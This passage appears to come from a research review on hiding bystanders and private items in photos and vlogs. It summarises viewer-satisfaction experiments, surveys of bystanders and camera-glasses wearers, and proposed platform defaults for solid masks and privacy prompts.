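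Viewers mind much less when the hidden item is not the subject of the picture. In *Viewer Experience of Obscuring Scene Elements in Photos to Enhance Privacy* (2018), Hasan, Hassan and colleagues showed 570 people photographs in which a filter hid something private, such as a document, a computer screen or a person's clothes. A solid mask cut the share who could read the text on a screen from 94% to zero, and on a document from 91% to zero. Photographs with small or unimportant items hidden still looked good to viewers. Filtering the whole picture, which might hide where someone was, made it much less appealing.

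These results suggest that creators would lose little by covering a phone screen or a parcel label with a solid mask. Strong blur also made such text unreadable to the participants, but they were reading by eye, and software can sometimes reverse a blur. A solid mask is therefore the better choice for small items.

In *Can Privacy Be Satisfying?*, a follow-up experiment with 653 people, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to compensate for the damage by making the rest of the photograph more attractive. They corrected its colours, turned it into a cartoon or gave it the style of a Matisse painting. None of these effects significantly increased viewers' satisfaction.

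In this experiment, masks lowered average satisfaction by 0.4–0.7 points for five of the six things tested, including a person's clothes, and raised it slightly for laundry. Li and colleagues found a much larger drop of 2.4 points for a mask over a whole person. Their participants saw masked and untouched pictures in the same session, so the masks would have stood out, whereas each participant in the 2019 experiment saw only one treatment. Someone scrolling through a feed also sees both, so the larger drop may better predict how viewers would react to a friend behind a black box.

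In all these experiments, participants rated still photographs of strangers. A box that follows the friend through a 20-second vlog could irritate viewers more than one in a photograph, or viewers might soon stop noticing it.

### What bystanders want

People who appear in other people's videos have different priorities from those who film. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 people in China as potential bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers of camera glasses. Both groups considered the same six situations, including a travel vlog filmed in the street with companions and a workout filmed among strangers at a gym.

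Depending on the situation, 65–90% of surveyed bystanders said they would take some defensive action, most often avoiding the camera. They wanted more control over how footage was shared than wearers were willing to give, and they cared more than wearers did about giving consent beforehand. The two groups did not differ significantly overall on face blurring, so it may be an easier compromise than asking everyone for permission.

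Wang and colleagues then asked ten researchers or designers and ten owners of camera glasses to rate 12 protective measures. Automatic face blurring scored about 5.5 out of 7 for protection, but participants saw practical problems:

- One owner could record only four ten-minute videos before the battery died, and expected blurring to reduce that further.
- Another asked whom the software would blur if the person he meant to film was at the edge of the picture.
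- A researcher said that bystanders would still feel uncomfortable, because they would not know that the glasses were hiding their faces.

The first two problems matter less when the creator edits the video before posting it, because a phone can process the video while it charges and the creator can tell the software who the main subject is. Bystanders would still have no way of knowing.

In a larger survey, the commercial review site Security.org questioned 1,096 adults in the United States about camera glasses in July 2026 for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). Of these, 72% were at least somewhat worried about someone secretly recording them in public, and 85% supported a law requiring a visible signal during recording. Only 8% had changed their behaviour because of the glasses. The survey did not ask about blurring, so it does not measure demand for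 obfuscation.

Few people had changed their behaviour, but the others may still have been sincere. Only about 5% of US adults own such glasses, so many people may never have knowingly met a wearer, and a passer-by can do little about a hidden camera.

In the Chinese survey, 60% of camera-glasses wearers chose telling people aloud as a way to improve on the recording light. But when Security.org asked 103 US owners what they did when recording in public, only 4% said they always told people nearby and 7% said they often did, while 23% said they never did. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys covered different countries and most of the Chinese wearers had not yet used such glasses. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that what people say they favor is a poor guide to what they do when filming.

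### Why wishes and behaviour differ

Usage figures for existing tools would be the best evidence of demand, but none of these interviews, experiments or surveys reports how many creators use YouTube's face blur or similar tools. The closest evidence is that many people downloaded the cloaking tool Fawkes, although few use cloaking tools regularly.

Creators have to edit the video now, while any harm is uncertain and may come much later. One participant in *Through Their Eyes* took no precautions partly because the short-term risks of a leak "are not visible". Doubts about whether mosaics work make the effort seem even less worthwhile.

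The person who edits a video to hide someone is often not the person being protected. A vlogger who spends an hour hiding her friend protects the friend but ends up with a less attractive video. *Photo privacy conflicts in social media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) treats a picture of several people as something they own together, because whoever uploads it can harm the others. According to Hasan and colleagues, people mostly settle disputes over such pictures by posting the whole picture or not posting it at all. Blurring one person would be an obvious compromise, but the uploader has to take the trouble to do it.

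Some of the apparent gap exists because people also protect their privacy without using blur tools. In the 2017 experiment, 53% of participants had decided against posting a photo for privacy reasons. Many people who never use a blur tool may care a great deal about privacy and keep their most sensitive pictures to themselves.

A blur tool could make things worse for people who had held back a photo. Of these people, 56% (30% of all participants) said they would post the photo if they could alter it. Their most popular choice was face blur, but viewers could still identify 64% of people whose faces were blurred. A tool that leads people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private needs to protect them much better than face blur does.

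### What defaults might change

Most platforms leave everything visible unless the creator decides otherwise. Masking by default could help people who want protection but don't get round to it, and people who don't care either way. The participant who wasn't worried about revealing a school might leave an automatic mask in place if removing it took any effort. None of these studies tested that, and creators would probably switch off any default that spoiled their videos.

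The viewer experiments suggest which defaults creators might tolerate. An app could put solid masks on screens, documents and number plates in the background, and let the creator remove any of them with one tap. It could do the same for strangers' faces, perhaps with avatars, which viewers like better than masks. It should ask the creator about the friend's face, because the friend is part of the reason for making the video. This would also stop people from choosing a weak filter out of habit.

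Prompts leave the creator in control, as many participants wanted, but they can backfire. *Socio Technical Strategies for Enhancing Privacy in Photo Sharing* summarises a 2021 experiment on sharing funny photos of other people. Asking participants to consider other people's perspectives increased sharing, especially of positive photos by people who enjoyed humour or used it to cheer themselves up. A prompt like "Think about how your friend would feel" could therefore encourage a vlogger to post a clip if she is sure her friend would find it funny. "The shop sign at 0:07 shows where your friend works" is a better prompt because it points out something she may not have noticed.

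A platform could test this by randomly giving some creators no tool, some a prompt and some automatic masks that they can remove. It should count how many masks creators keep and how many viewers watch to the end. It should also ask creators whether they would have posted the video without the tool, and have people who know the bystanders try to recognise them in the videos.
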